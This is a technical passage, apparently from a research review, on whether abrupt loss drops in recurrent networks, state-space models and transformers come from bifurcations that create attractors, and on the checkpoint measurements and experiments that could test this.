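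Writing out the states also avoids the latching–gradient trade-off. During training, the model receives the correct previous states and a target for every new one, as in teacher forcing, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass back through a long chain of updates. A parity task that gives only the final answer provides no targets for the intermediate states.

Whether the loop lasts indefinitely depends on how the model finds its next input. The models in the table trained on sequences of up to 20 elements, and an answer counted as correct only if every state was right.

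| Length | Transformer with written states | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.868 | 1 |
| 23 | 0.527 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.088 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |

Occasional random errors cannot explain this decline, because accuracy at length 30 would still be about 98.5 per cent if the error rate per step were the same as at length 20. The update itself must have stopped working properly, probably because the model has to find the right input in an ever longer text. Liu and colleagues avoided this failure on parity and bracket matching by combining written states with a bias towards recent positions, and their models stayed accurate on the longer sequences tested. The term "attractor" fits better the more nearly each step depends only on the latest state and the next input.

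### Why failure at greater lengths matters

Near an attractor, small errors stay within a limit that does not depend on sequence length. A network with the right attractors that moves between them correctly for every input should therefore still work on longer sequences of the same symbols.

The ordinary transformers that Li, Guo and Andreas studied were nearly perfectly accurate up to about the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. The parity-associative models tracked parity accurately at greater lengths than they tracked the exact state, which fits two separate computations better than a single stored state. Such failures are strong evidence against an attractor that carries the complete state from one position to the next, but weaker evidence that there is no attractor at all, because a model that writes out its states can hold its state correctly and still look up the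 wrong input.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers learned state tracking fairly efficiently at one fixed length but needed much more data to learn it at several lengths. A recurrent network uses the same update at every length, so training on short sequences also helps on long ones.

Models that combine attention with a recurrent network can learn a shortcut that relies on attention, even when the recurrent part could solve the task. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) tested this by training the attention part later. The delay prevented the shortcut, and the model could still track state on longer sequences and use attention to recall specific items.

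## What can be measured at a training checkpoint

A checkpoint contains all the weights, so an experimenter can run the saved model on any input, stop it partway, disturb it and compute its derivatives. Repeating a measurement on checkpoints from before, during and after a drop in loss gives much more information than the loss curve. But every measurement described here can give a positive result for the wrong reason.

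### Fixed-point search and continuation

In a nonlinear recurrent network, one can search for attractors directly. The experimenter holds the weights and the input constant, starts from many states that the network visits during the task, and adjusts each state h to minimise

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|².

If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point, and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there usually show whether it is stable. A search for cycles of k steps applies F k times instead of once. Each evaluation takes only a few steps of the network, so the search can be run from thousands of starting states, but it can still miss an attractor.

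SCYFI solves exactly for the fixed points and cycles of piecewise-linear networks. Eisenmann and colleagues ran it on successive training epochs to show what happened around the loss jump in their neuron model. They projected every fixed point and cycle onto one direction in state space and plotted the positions against the epoch. A bifurcation appears in the plot as a branch that starts, ends or changes stability. The exact solution requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible if the fixed points form a continuous line, so SCYFI suits latches better than line attractors.

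Continuation follows a known fixed point while the weights change gradually. Between two checkpoints, one can move the weights along a straight line in small steps, solve for the fixed point h again after each step, and check whether an eigenvalue has reached magnitude 1. If the two checkpoints have different numbers of attractors, any continuous path between them crosses a bifurcation. But training probably took a different path from the straight line, so this method can't show at which training step the bifurcation happened. Continuation also misses attractors that appear far from the known branch, so each checkpoint still needs a fresh search.

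The most common error is to count a slow point as a fixed point. In the ghost model dκ/dt = κ² + r with r = 0.0001, the state moves slowest at κ = 0, where half the squared speed, q, is 5 × 10⁻⁹. A search with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would accept this as a fixed point, but the model has none, and a state that starts at zero escapes after about 157 time units. As the tolerance is tightened, q falls to the limit of numerical precision near a fixed point but stops falling above that limit at a slow point.

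Fixed points estimated from recorded activity alone are less reliable than those computed using the weights. In *Empirical fixed point bifurcation analysis*, Bohner and Sahani (2018) simulated the map x(t+1) = r x(t) − x(t)³ with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added at each step. Without noise, the pitchfork occurs at r = 1, and at r = 1.15 the stable points lie at ±0.39. With noise, the bifurcation appeared at a larger r, and their analysis could not detect fixed points separated by about the size of the noise. Varying natural input could have similar effects.

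Solving a single matrix equation gives the fixed point of a linear recurrence, so no search is needed. An ordinary transformer has no map F along the sequence. The closest substitutes are the repeated layer of a looped transformer and the loop formed when a model's generated text is fed back as input.

### Transition matrices and their products

For a linear recurrence, the experimenter feeds in each input symbol and records the eigenvalues of the resulting transition matrix. In a model that has nearly learned parity, the input 0 might give an eigenvalue of 1 and the input 1 an eigenvalue of −0.999. In Mamba, the same token can give different eigenvalues in different contexts, because the step size in each layer also depends on earlier tokens, through a short convolution and the layers below. It is therefore better to record the spread of eigenvalues over many contexts than to test each token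 alone.

The second step is to estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent from the product of the matrices along real sequences. Diagonal models need only one forward pass. For other models, one can push a few vectors through the sequence, regularly rescaling them and making them perpendicular again so that they don't overflow or collapse onto one direction. On random bits, the parity model has an exponent of about −0.0005 per symbol, so its memory halves roughly every 1,400 symbols.

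The largest exponent may belong to a component that the model doesn't use. If a component has a factor of 1 from the start of training but nothing writes to it, the exponent is zero at every checkpoint. Comparing two runs that differ only in an early symbol avoids this problem, because the gap between them includes only components that the symbol affected.

For a nonlinear network, the Jacobians along a trajectory replace the transition matrices, but a negative exponent no longer implies that the network forgets its initial state. A tanh unit with recurrent weight 2 can hold either of two stable states, and its exponent at each is about −1.8. A unit with weight 0.17 has almost the same exponent, but it has only one attractor and retains nothing about its initial state. Running each unit from several initial states and checking whether all the runs converge distinguishes the two cases.

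In a transformer, one can instead take the derivative of a late output with respect to an early token's embedding, average it over many sequences, and plot it against the distance between the two positions. This measures how far information and gradients reach. A long reach doesn't imply a stored state, because attention can read the early position directly.

### The perturb-and-recover test

An attractor corrects errors, and the simplest way to check for this correction is to disturb the hidden state. The experimenter runs the model partway through a sequence, copies it, adds a small disturbance to the copy's hidden state, and continues both runs on the same input. After n more steps, the experimenter measures the gap between the two states relative to the size of the stored signal. Each disturbance requires one extra forward pass and no gradients.

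The table compares three units after a disturbance of 0.1. The latch has weight 2 and rests near 0.96. The linear units store a value of 1. The linear unit with a = −1 receives repeated 1s as input, and each 1 reverses the sign of its stored value.

| Unit | Steps after the disturbance | Remaining error | Size of the signal | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh latch | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.96 | 0.05% |
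| Linear, a = −1 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Linear, a = 0.99 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.37 | 10% |

Only the latch corrects the error. At a = 0.99, the error shrinks to 0.037, but the signal shrinks by the same factor, so a plot of the error alone would wrongly suggest recovery.

Varying the size of the disturbance gives a second check. After a push of 0.9 towards zero, the latch returns to its original state and the final gap is zero. A push of 1.0 takes it across the basin boundary, and the final gap is 1.92, the distance between the two attractors. Plotting the final gap against the initial one therefore gives a step for the latch, but a straight line for a linear recurrence, where the two gaps are always proportional.

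Normalization can look like error correction. Suppose a linear layer stores the vector (1, 0) and divides it by its length before passing it on. If a disturbance changes the state to (1.1, 0), the output stays the same, although the error is still in the state. A disturbance to (1, 0.1) rotates the output by 5.7 degrees, so the error remains visible. Testing disturbances in several directions, or measuring the state before normalization, therefore distinguishes normalization from error correction. If the model feeds the normalized state back into its next update, errors in length do disappear, but the recurrence is no longer linear.

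A readout that reports only the sign of the state also hides errors. For all three units in the table, the answer stays correct after the disturbance, so a test based on accuracy would credit all of them with recovery. Repeating the disturbance reveals the difference. If something pushes the state 0.1 towards zero at every step, the latch settles at about 0.83 and keeps its memory indefinitely. A linear unit with a = 1 reaches zero after ten steps. (For a = −1, the push has to change sign along with the state, because pushes in a fixed direction cancel every two steps.)

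The test also has to last long enough, because disturbances decay slowly near a bifurcation, as Hazelden and Shea-Brown note, and a newly formed latch would be near one. With weight 1.1, reducing an error from 0.1 to 0.0005 takes about 27 steps instead of three, so in a short test a weak latch could look like a marginally stable memory. The disturbance must also reach the layer that holds the memory, since a higher layer disturbed on its own can recover just from the input it gets from the lower one.

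In a transformer, one can disturb the keys and values stored for one position and measure how the outputs change at later positions. The stored vectors stay disturbed, but attention can dilute the error. If attention is uniform, an error of 0.1 in one value changes the output by 0.01 at position 10 and by 0.0001 at position 1,000. The correct information in that value is diluted by the same factor, as it is at a = 0.99.

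### Norm and rank of the parameter-to-state Jacobian

Near a bifurcation, the norm of the parameter-to-state Jacobian J can peak while its effective rank falls. Both can be measured at a checkpoint, on a fixed batch of sequences, using the matrix K = JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel. K is usually too large to store. For example, with 100 time steps, 100 sequences and 100 hidden units, it has 10¹² entries.

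Hazelden (2025), in *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation*, avoids building K. The method draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1. A backward pass gives Jᵀv, and forward-mode differentiation turns this into Kv. The average of vᵀKv over many such vectors is the trace of K, which equals the squared norm of J. If K has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, v = (1, 1) gives 6 and v = (1, −1) gives 2, and their average of 4 is the trace. The average of |Kv|² estimates the trace of K², and the effective rank is

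(trace of K)² / (trace of K²).

A matrix with one eigenvalue of 100 and ten of 1 has an effective rank of about 1.2, although its ordinary rank is 11.

For accurate estimates, Hazelden recommends the Hutch++ refinement, which uses some of the random vectors to find the directions in which K is largest, calculates their contribution exactly and estimates the rest by sampling. For a GRU network with 64 units, 15 time steps and 50 sequences, computing the exact trace took 1,558 seconds. A version of the estimator that needs only forward-mode differentiation came within 1 per cent in less than 0.1 seconds, and Hutch++ came within 0.01 per cent in about ten seconds.

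The method requires little enough computation to use during training. *Spectral Reach* (2026) estimates that a related measurement with ten random vectors would add 22 per cent to the number of forward and backward passes. By its formula for this overhead, that corresponds to measuring about one training step in a hundred. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) reports the number of random vectors and gives bootstrap confidence intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the measurements. Without such intervals, it is hard to tell whether a small dip in effective rank is sampling error.

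A low effective rank is easy to find without a bifurcation. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* (Shukla, 2025) proves that for infinitely wide networks at initialization, the effective rank approaches a constant as the number of independent data points grows. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) shows the effective rank falling early in training in an image classifier without recurrence. That paper's values can't be compared directly with Hazelden's because it defines effective rank by the entropy of the eigenvalues, which gives about 1.7 instead of 1.2 for the example above.

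Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Empirical NTK*, explain part of this by separating K into two effects. One is how a change in the state spreads through the rest of the model. The other depends only on the activity that the weights multiply, such as inputs and hidden states. If that activity follows a few simple patterns over time, gradient descent can easily change the state only along similar patterns. In an attention block with one-dimensional inputs, K had a single substantial pattern over time, and adding input dimensions increased the number of patterns. In a recurrent network, large random recurrent weights also reduced K's rank, because a few unstable directions dominated. A study should therefore use the same batch at every checkpoint and report how the activity changes.

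Their GRU experiment shows what K can add. The network had to reproduce a two-dimensional stimulus after a delay. From a standard initialization, where its state settled to a single fixed point without input, stochastic gradient descent stalled after learning one of the target's three patterns. A network that started with five other stable fixed points learned steadily. Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales the gradient with structured matrices, overcame the stall. K's alignment with a missing pattern began to rise before that pattern was clearly visible in the hidden state, at around iteration 750. The difference between the two initializations suggests that attractors can help learning when they exist from the start. However, the two initial networks also differed in how active they were during the response period, and Hazelden and colleagues favour that explanation.

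Whether alignment appears to rise or fall can depend on how it is normalized. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) divides the strength of K along the target by a norm of K, and finds that during a plateau the result can rise or dip before the loss drops, depending on the norm. For example, suppose K starts with ten eigenvalues of 1, one of them along the target, and later has an eigenvalue of 2 along the target, one of 4 in another direction and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the target eigenvalue by the sum of the eigenvalues gives a rise from 0.10 to 0.33, while dividing it by the largest eigenvalue gives a fall from 1 to 0.5. The norm of K alone is no more reliable, since it also grows in ordinary training, and *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) finds that this growth does not by itself explain why learning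 speeds up.

The calculation works for any differentiable model. In a transformer, the activations at every layer and position replace the hidden states. Hazelden and colleagues checked their formula on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. But a peak in a transformer can't come from a fixed point losing stability along the sequence. In a linear recurrence, a lengthening memory can produce the same peak.

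### Gradient norm and Hessian eigenvalues

To detect a saddle, the experimenter computes the gradient on a large batch and then the most negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, which show whether the loss curves downwards in some direction. Pearlmutter's 1994 method multiplies the Hessian by a vector exactly, without storing the matrix, in a small multiple of the time needed to compute one gradient. Repeating this multiplication, usually tens or hundreds of times, finds the extreme eigenvalues.

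For the two-weight loss ½(1 − ab)² with a = b = 0.001, near the saddle at the origin, the gradient has norm 0.0014 and the Hessian's eigenvalues are about 1 and −1. The gradient is also close to zero at the solution a = b = 1, but the eigenvalues there are 2 and 0. With very small training steps, the weights should leave the saddle along the negative eigenvalue's eigenvector, growing exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue's magnitude, which is a hundredfold in about 4.6 units of training time. Checking this growth against later checkpoints gives much better evidence of a saddle than a negative eigenvalue alone, because large networks often have small negative eigenvalues throughout training.

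A small gradient alone does not identify its cause, which could be a saddle, a minimum, a long sequence that ends in a latch, or a border-collision bifurcation. Averaging over too few examples can also hide a gradient that is close to zero, because the average varies randomly between batches.

The Hessian can also fail to reveal a saddle. If the output depends on a product of three weights, as in linear attention with separate keys and queries, the Hessian is exactly zero when all three weights are zero. With each weight at 0.01 and the loss ½(1 − abc)², the most negative eigenvalue is only −0.02. The weights eventually escape this region and the loss drops, although an experimenter might reasonably have called the region flat. With Adam, the direction and speed of escape may both differ from those implied by the plain Hessian.

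The procedure is the same for recurrent networks, state-space models and transformers. But like the local learning coefficient, it can't show whether the hidden state gained an attractor.

### The longest sequence solved

Measuring the longest sequence that a model can solve requires no access to its internals. The experimenter chooses an accuracy threshold, tests the model on new random sequences, doubles their length until accuracy falls below the threshold, and then tests intermediate lengths to locate the point of failure. Ten doublings increase the length from 10 symbols to 10,240. If the model gives an answer at every position, one batch of long sequences is enough to plot the whole curve of accuracy against length. With 200 sequences, the accuracy of a model that guesses at random on a two-way task has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the threshold should be well above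 50 per cent.

This measurement tests the earlier prediction that a linear memory lengthens gradually, while a latch improves accuracy at all lengths together, but the readout can distort the result. For example, a linear parity model that multiplies its state by −0.99 for each 1 works for about 230 ones if the output layer needs a signal of at least 0.1. If the output layer reads only the sign, the same recurrence works until the state becomes too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers, after about 8,700 ones. A jump in solvable length between two checkpoints could therefore come from a change in the readout, and measuring the recurrent factors at both checkpoints would reveal this.

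Random bit strings contain about equal numbers of zeros and ones, so strings made up almost entirely of one symbol should be tested separately. A transformer may fail on long inputs because they include positions that did not occur in training. If the model's position encoding allows it, shifting short sequences to later positions helps distinguish this problem from a failure to track the state.

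### How the measurements bear on each account

The table lists what to expect around a drop in loss under each account. Bold cells mark results that favour one account over the other two. These results do not rule out the other accounts, since a network can escape a saddle and gain an attractor during the same drop. The Bayesian column has no bold cells because testing that account requires new training runs with different amounts of data.

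| Measurement | Bifurcation that creates a latch | Saddle escape | Bayesian transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point search | **New attractors appear** | No prediction | No prediction |
| Products of Jacobians or transition matrices | Exponent near zero at the bifurcation, negative afterwards | No general prediction | No prediction |
| Perturb and recover | **Errors shrink while the signal stays** | No prediction | No prediction |
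| Jacobian norm and effective rank | Norm peaks and rank falls | Possible if a linear memory lengthens | No prediction |
| Gradient norm and Hessian | Gradient may vanish or explode | **Small gradient, then exit along a direction of negative curvature** | No specific prediction |
| Longest sequence solved | Accuracy improves at all lengths together | Depends on the solution learned | No prediction |

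## What a checkpoint study would have to find to settle the question

A single checkpoint describes a network at only one moment, so a study needs several checkpoints from each run to test the bifurcation account. The study has to find a change in stability before the loss drops in every run that learns the task, and no such change in runs that never learn.

### Findings that would confirm or refute the claims

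The classical account predicts three events in order for a nonlinear recurrent network: the network gains a second attractor under a blank input, different input histories lead it into different basins, and the loss drops. If the loss drops before the second attractor appears, the attractor can't have caused the drop. If networks that never learn gain the same attractors, the attractors are not enough to produce the drop.

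The table gives the corresponding predictions for the other models.

| Models | If a bifurcation causes the drop | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Selective SSMs | A layer starts to correct errors in its state, then the loss drops | Memory lengthens without error correction, and the loss drops once it spans the training sequences |
| Linear recurrences with negative or non-diagonal transitions | Two states become attractors under the same input, then accuracy rises at all lengths together | The eigenvalues approach magnitude 1, the loss drops at the training length, and longer sequences follow gradually |
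| Transformers that write out their states | The loop through the text starts to correct errors, then the loss drops | Attention shifts to the relevant positions, then the loss drops, with errors in the written states still uncorrected |

Algebra already rules out the middle column for both kinds of linear recurrence while the model reads supplied text in exact arithmetic. An experimenter who found error correction in such a layer should repeat the test at higher numerical precision, because rounding can produce it. A weaker claim remains open, that the loss drops because the memory has become long enough. If so, the share of an early signal that survives until the answer must rise shortly before the drop in every run that learns, and stay low in the others. A run in which that share was high long before the drop would count against the claim.

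An ordinary transformer that answers directly has no recurrent state, so no checkpoint result could confirm that it forms attractors in the original sense.

Testing the latching–gradient trade-off requires measuring, at each checkpoint, how much of an early difference survives to the end of the sequence and how much of the gradient survives back to that early point. The trade-off holds if the gradient collapses as the memory becomes robust, and fails if the model keeps both. In a single linear recurrent layer, both measurements come from the same matrix product, so a lasting memory must keep its gradient. In a transformer, the experimenter has to check whether the gradients to both the stored value and the attention scores survive.

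Testing whether the predicted order appears in every run takes many runs. If it appears in ten runs out of ten, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 runs the upper limit falls to about 10 per cent, and with 100 runs to 3 per cent. This many runs is practical for small networks, since *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports training more than 35,000 of them on delayed-cue tasks.

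### Causes and by-products

On a fixed set of test sequences, the loss depends only on the weights. When the loss drops, many other quantities computed from the weights also change, some a little earlier. In the tanh unit with recurrent weight ab, two attractors appear during the drop even though the loss doesn't depend on the hidden state. Two changes can also share a cause. In the linear integrator, growing read-in and read-out weights lower the loss directly and also drive the change in the recurrent weights.

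Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues make the same objection in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They say earlier work on transformers gave only correlational evidence because it analysed saved checkpoints. Their alternative, clamping, holds chosen activations at set values throughout training. They used it on a two-layer transformer whose loss stayed near ln 2 while it guessed between two labels, then fell suddenly as induction heads formed. When any one of the eight second-layer heads was the only one active during training, the model still learned the task, but somewhat later than the full network.

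In the fully trained network, removing any one of those heads lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, because the others compensated. A study of bifurcations could run into the same redundancy. If an experimenter stops one unit from becoming a latch, another may take its place, so an intervention has to cover every unit that could hold the memory.

### One task, from linear to nonlinear recurrence

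A single set of networks could span the range from linear to nonlinear recurrence. Let z = a(x)h + b(x) be the usual linear update, and let the next state be

h(t+1) = (1 − m) z + m tanh(z).

The experimenter fixes the mixing weight m before training. At m = 0 the recurrence is linear, and at m = 1 it is an ordinary tanh unit with input-dependent weights. With b = 0 and a constant factor a, the resting state at zero loses stability at a = 1 for every m. The unit has two attractors only if a lies between 1 and 1/(1 − m), so its behavior above a = 1 depends on m.

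| m | Factors that give two attractors | Example | Error left after one step near an attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1 to 1.11 | a = 1.05 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 2 | a = 1.5 | 76% |
| 1 | All above 1 | a = 2 | 17% |

Parity is a suitable task for every value of *m*. If an input of 0 multiplies the state by *a* and an input of 1 multiplies it by −*a*, each 1 moves the state from one attractor to the other. At *m* = 0, only *a* = 1 solves parity for sequences of every length. At *m* = 0.5, any *a* between 1 and 2 does. If new attractors cause the sudden drop, the networks with *m* = 0 should learn differently from the rest. If the plateau and the drop look the same at *m* = 0 and *m* = 1, a cause that both networks share, such as a saddle, explains them better.

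Brenner and Koppe use a similar scale in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, but they vary the number of nonlinear units. With little data, or on tasks that require discrete switching, networks with few nonlinear units often matched or outperformed fully nonlinear ones. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI benefits from measured non-linearity*, slow linear dynamics often carried the memory, while the nonlinear units acted as switches. A network that can form attractors may therefore store its memory without them, so the experimenter has to test for attractors in the trained networks at every m.

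A transformer has no h for m to act on, so it needs a separate set of runs on the same strings, some with the running parity written out. The task has to stay exactly the same throughout, because in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, even adding a time period after the response changed the memory mechanism that networks learned.

Checkpoints also have to be frequent enough to show the order of the events. In the one-weight parity model, most of the loss disappeared within five steps, so a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would miss the order. A network with 10,000 weights takes up 40 kilobytes, so saving it at each of 150,000 steps needs only 6 gigabytes. For a larger model, the experimenter can save occasional checkpoints with the optimiser's state and the data order, then rerun the stretch around the drop in loss and save every step.

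Unlike a bifurcation, a gradually lengthening memory has no natural threshold, so whether it "became long" before or after the drop can depend on whether the threshold is a factor of 0.9 or 0.99. The study should set such thresholds in advance and report whether other reasonable thresholds change the order.

### Blocking and forcing the crossing

The simplest intervention is to prevent the bifurcation and see whether the loss still drops, but this may also leave the network unable to solve the task, which would be enough to keep the loss high. For example, Mamba's failure on parity with positive factors shows that it needs negative factors for the task, but not what makes a drop in loss sudden.

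A cap just below the boundary avoids this problem. If training keeps the magnitude of a at or below 0.999, no value of m allows two attractors. A linear unit still keeps 96 per cent of its signal over 40 bits, and a tanh unit that starts at 0.5 still has a state of about 0.18, so both can solve strings of that length. (In a network with many units, the cap applies to the norm of the transition matrix.) If the loss plateaus and drops as before, the bifurcation is not the cause. A later or more gradual drop would support the bifurcation account, unless similar limits on other weights have the same effect.

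An experimenter can also test the claim by forcing the crossing. When a network with m = 1 and a = 0.9 is on the plateau, the experimenter can make three copies, leave one unchanged, and raise a to 0.999 in the second and to 1.1 in the third. The second copy gains a longer memory but no new attractor, while the third gains both. If the loss drops early only in the third copy, attractors matter, but if it drops equally early in the second and third, a longer memory is enough.

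If an SSM has constant eigenvalues, the experimenter can clamp them during training. If the clamped model's loss still plateaus and then drops, a change in its stability can't be responsible. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) found that SSMs with clamped eigenvalues performed better than SSMs whose eigenvalues could change. Training lengthened the memory of the unclamped models, but those that started with poorly chosen eigenvalues never reached the memory that well-chosen ones gave before any training. The output weights changed considerably, and the paper suggests that SSMs may learn mainly through parameters other than the eigenvalues.

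In Mamba, the experimenter has to clamp A and also freeze the gate that computes the step size Δ, ideally at values from a checkpoint where the memory is already long enough for the task.

Reducing the initial read-out weights helps to detect saddles, because it should lengthen a plateau near a saddle without changing the initial recurrent map. If the drop in loss then comes later but the bifurcation does not, the two events are separate. However, the bifurcation may also come later, because the gradient for the recurrent weights passes through the read-out. In that case the test doesn't decide between the two explanations.

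Eisenmann and colleagues used generalized teacher forcing to avoid certain bifurcations, which is a precedent for blocking them. But the method also shrinks every Jacobian during training, so a smoother loss curve doesn't by itself show that avoiding the bifurcations smoothed it.

### Matches that happen by chance

Suppose a run has 200 checkpoints and ten loss jumps, and a search finds 20 transitions in the dynamics. If a jump counts as a match when it falls within one checkpoint of a transition, each transition covers three checkpoints. Together the 20 transitions cover up to 60 checkpoints, or 30 per cent of the run, so about three of the ten jumps will match by chance. Six or more would match by chance about 5 per cent of the time, and seven or more about 1 per cent.

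A prediction about order permits a narrower window. If the transition must come exactly one checkpoint before the jump, the 20 transitions cover only 10 per cent of the run. Chance would then produce one match on average, and four or more about 1 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that jumps and transitions are spread evenly over training, which is unlikely. Suppose 15 of the 20 transitions and eight of the ten jumps happen at random times in the first 50 checkpoints. With the original three-checkpoint window, a jump would count as a match at about 60 per cent of the early checkpoints and 10 per cent of the later ones. On average, five of the ten jumps would match by luck, so six matches would be unremarkable.

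A fairer baseline pairs the loss jumps of one run with the transitions of another run that differs only in its random seed. The two runs share the general course of training but not its exact timing. Ten runs give 90 such pairs. If jumps match transitions from their own run no more often than transitions from other runs, the matches reflect a common schedule. This comparison works only if the timing varies between seeds by more than the width of the matching window.

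Naming the decisive transition in advance helps even more. If each of ten runs has one jump and one predicted transition, and the timing is evenly spread, the two would coincide by chance in two or more runs less than 1 per cent of the time.

### The closest existing studies

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) tracked the dynamics of nonlinear networks as they learned to imitate random processes that move between a few hidden states. The networks first settled to a single fixed point, then went through an unstable phase, and ended with stable loops sustained by noise. The share of unstable eigenvalues rose sharply around the transition. The same sequence appeared for chains of two to five hidden states and for more complex processes. This is good evidence that training can reorganise a nonlinear network's attractors, but testing how this affects the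 loss would require training the same networks with the fixed point kept stable.

*Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* predicts both the change from chaotic to stable dynamics and the network's output throughout learning, and simulations agree with the predictions. A checkpoint study could calibrate its methods on this case because the theory gives the time course. But the transition stabilises chaotic activity rather than creating one latch for each answer.

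For SSMs, *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) shows the eigenvalues at the start, halfway point and end of training on an image task and a text task. In the LRU, the eigenvalues appeared to shift in a similar way across layers, while the shift was less pronounced in S4, an earlier SSM. Three snapshots can show that eigenvalues moved, but not whether they moved before the loss dropped.

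These studies and the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues each provide part of the design, but none compares linear and nonlinear recurrences on the same task while blocking the bifurcation.

### What released checkpoints permit

Several groups have released weights from the middle of training.

| Models | Type | Parameters | Saved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | 154 over 143,000 steps |
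| OLMo 2 | Transformer | 7, 13 and 32 billion | For the 7-billion model, up to step 928,646 |
| Olmo 3 | Transformer | 7 and 32 billion | Up to step 1,413,814 in the first stage |
| Parc | Transformer, Mamba and RWKV | 130 to 169 million | 73 over 4,000 steps |
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet with attention | 7 billion | Steps from all three pretraining stages |

Pythia has the best coverage of random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Each run has checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two up to 512, and then at every 1,000 steps. The paper links step 1,000 to the point where induction heads form, at about 2.5 billion tokens. With Pythia's batch size, that point is near step 1,200, between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000. These are too far apart to show the order of events within the best-known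 sudden change in transformers. Only two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, had loss spikes.

Researchers have measured many properties of the Pythia checkpoints, including benchmark accuracy, linguistic information in the representations and statistics of the weights. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked how attention specialises in resolving ambiguous words, using all 154 checkpoints of the smallest model but only 20 of the 410-million-parameter model. Because Pythia is a transformer, these measurements cannot reveal a bifurcation along the sequence.

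The OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 releases from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) cover much larger transformers. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints from both families, mostly at training steps that double from 1,000 upwards. Checkpoints spaced this way are better for tracking slow trends than for detecting sudden events.

Tests of mid-training weights can also underestimate what a model has learned. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run scored below models whose complete runs were 20 or 40 billion tokens. This is plausibly because the learning rate is still high in the middle of a long run. A high learning rate could also keep a recurrent factor further from 1 or −1 than it would be at the end of a complete run.

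Few SSMs are available with training checkpoints. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) lists ten official pretrained Mamba and Mamba-2 models, with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but each is a finished model, not a checkpoint from partway through training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, believe that their Parc models include the first Mamba and RWKV models released with training checkpoints. RWKV is a recurrent network designed for parallel training. They trained six seeds of each architecture on the same text in the same order.

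Michaelov and colleagues analysed ten of the 73 checkpoints. They measured benchmark performance and the probabilities the models gave to words, but not hidden-state dynamics. From step 80 on, the word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more between any two runs, even across architectures. All the models first tracked the frequencies of single words and then those of longer and longer word sequences. Mamba's recurrent layers can't form several attractors and the transformer has no recurrent state, so hidden-state bifurcations are not necessary for these phases. The comparison doesn't show what happens on tasks that require a latch.

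Olmo Hybrid is the most relevant large release. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) announced it in March 2026, and Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* explains how to load intermediate weights by stage and step, and how to list the available steps. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrence, and the fourth uses attention. According to Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, each head multiplies its state by

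α(I − 2βkkᵀ),

where k is a unit vector, α and β lie between 0 and 1, and all three depend on the input. The factor is α(1 − 2β) along k and α in every other direction. Both have magnitude below 1, so these layers can't latch in exact arithmetic, but the factor along k can become negative, as parity requires.

Counting sign changes in that factor would be misleading. If β starts near one half, as the sigmoid of a small number does, the factor starts near zero and almost any update can change its sign. The model also has 720 heads, 30 in each of its 24 recurrent layers. If each head had just one transition, at a random one of 200 checkpoints, nearly every checkpoint would be within one step of a transition in some head, and every loss jump would appear to match a transition.

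Merrill, Li and colleagues compare the full model with Olmo 3 on benchmarks, and test state tracking in separate models trained on synthetic data. In the state-tracking tests, the linear recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect as the number of updates grew, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. An experimenter could use saved weights from the full model to track its recurrent factors on code or permutation problems, but there is only one such pretraining run, so they couldn't test whether a result holds in every seed.

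The Parc models are a better place to start, because their training runs are short enough to repeat. Michaelov's *Parc-Mamba (Seed 5)* reports an average of about 42 hours per run on A100 graphics processors, so six Mamba runs with frozen gates would take roughly 250 hours. They could use the original seeds and data. But ordinary text doesn't specify which discrete states a model has to keep apart, so the experimenter would have to mix parity or permutation sequences into the training data and train new control runs on the same mixture.
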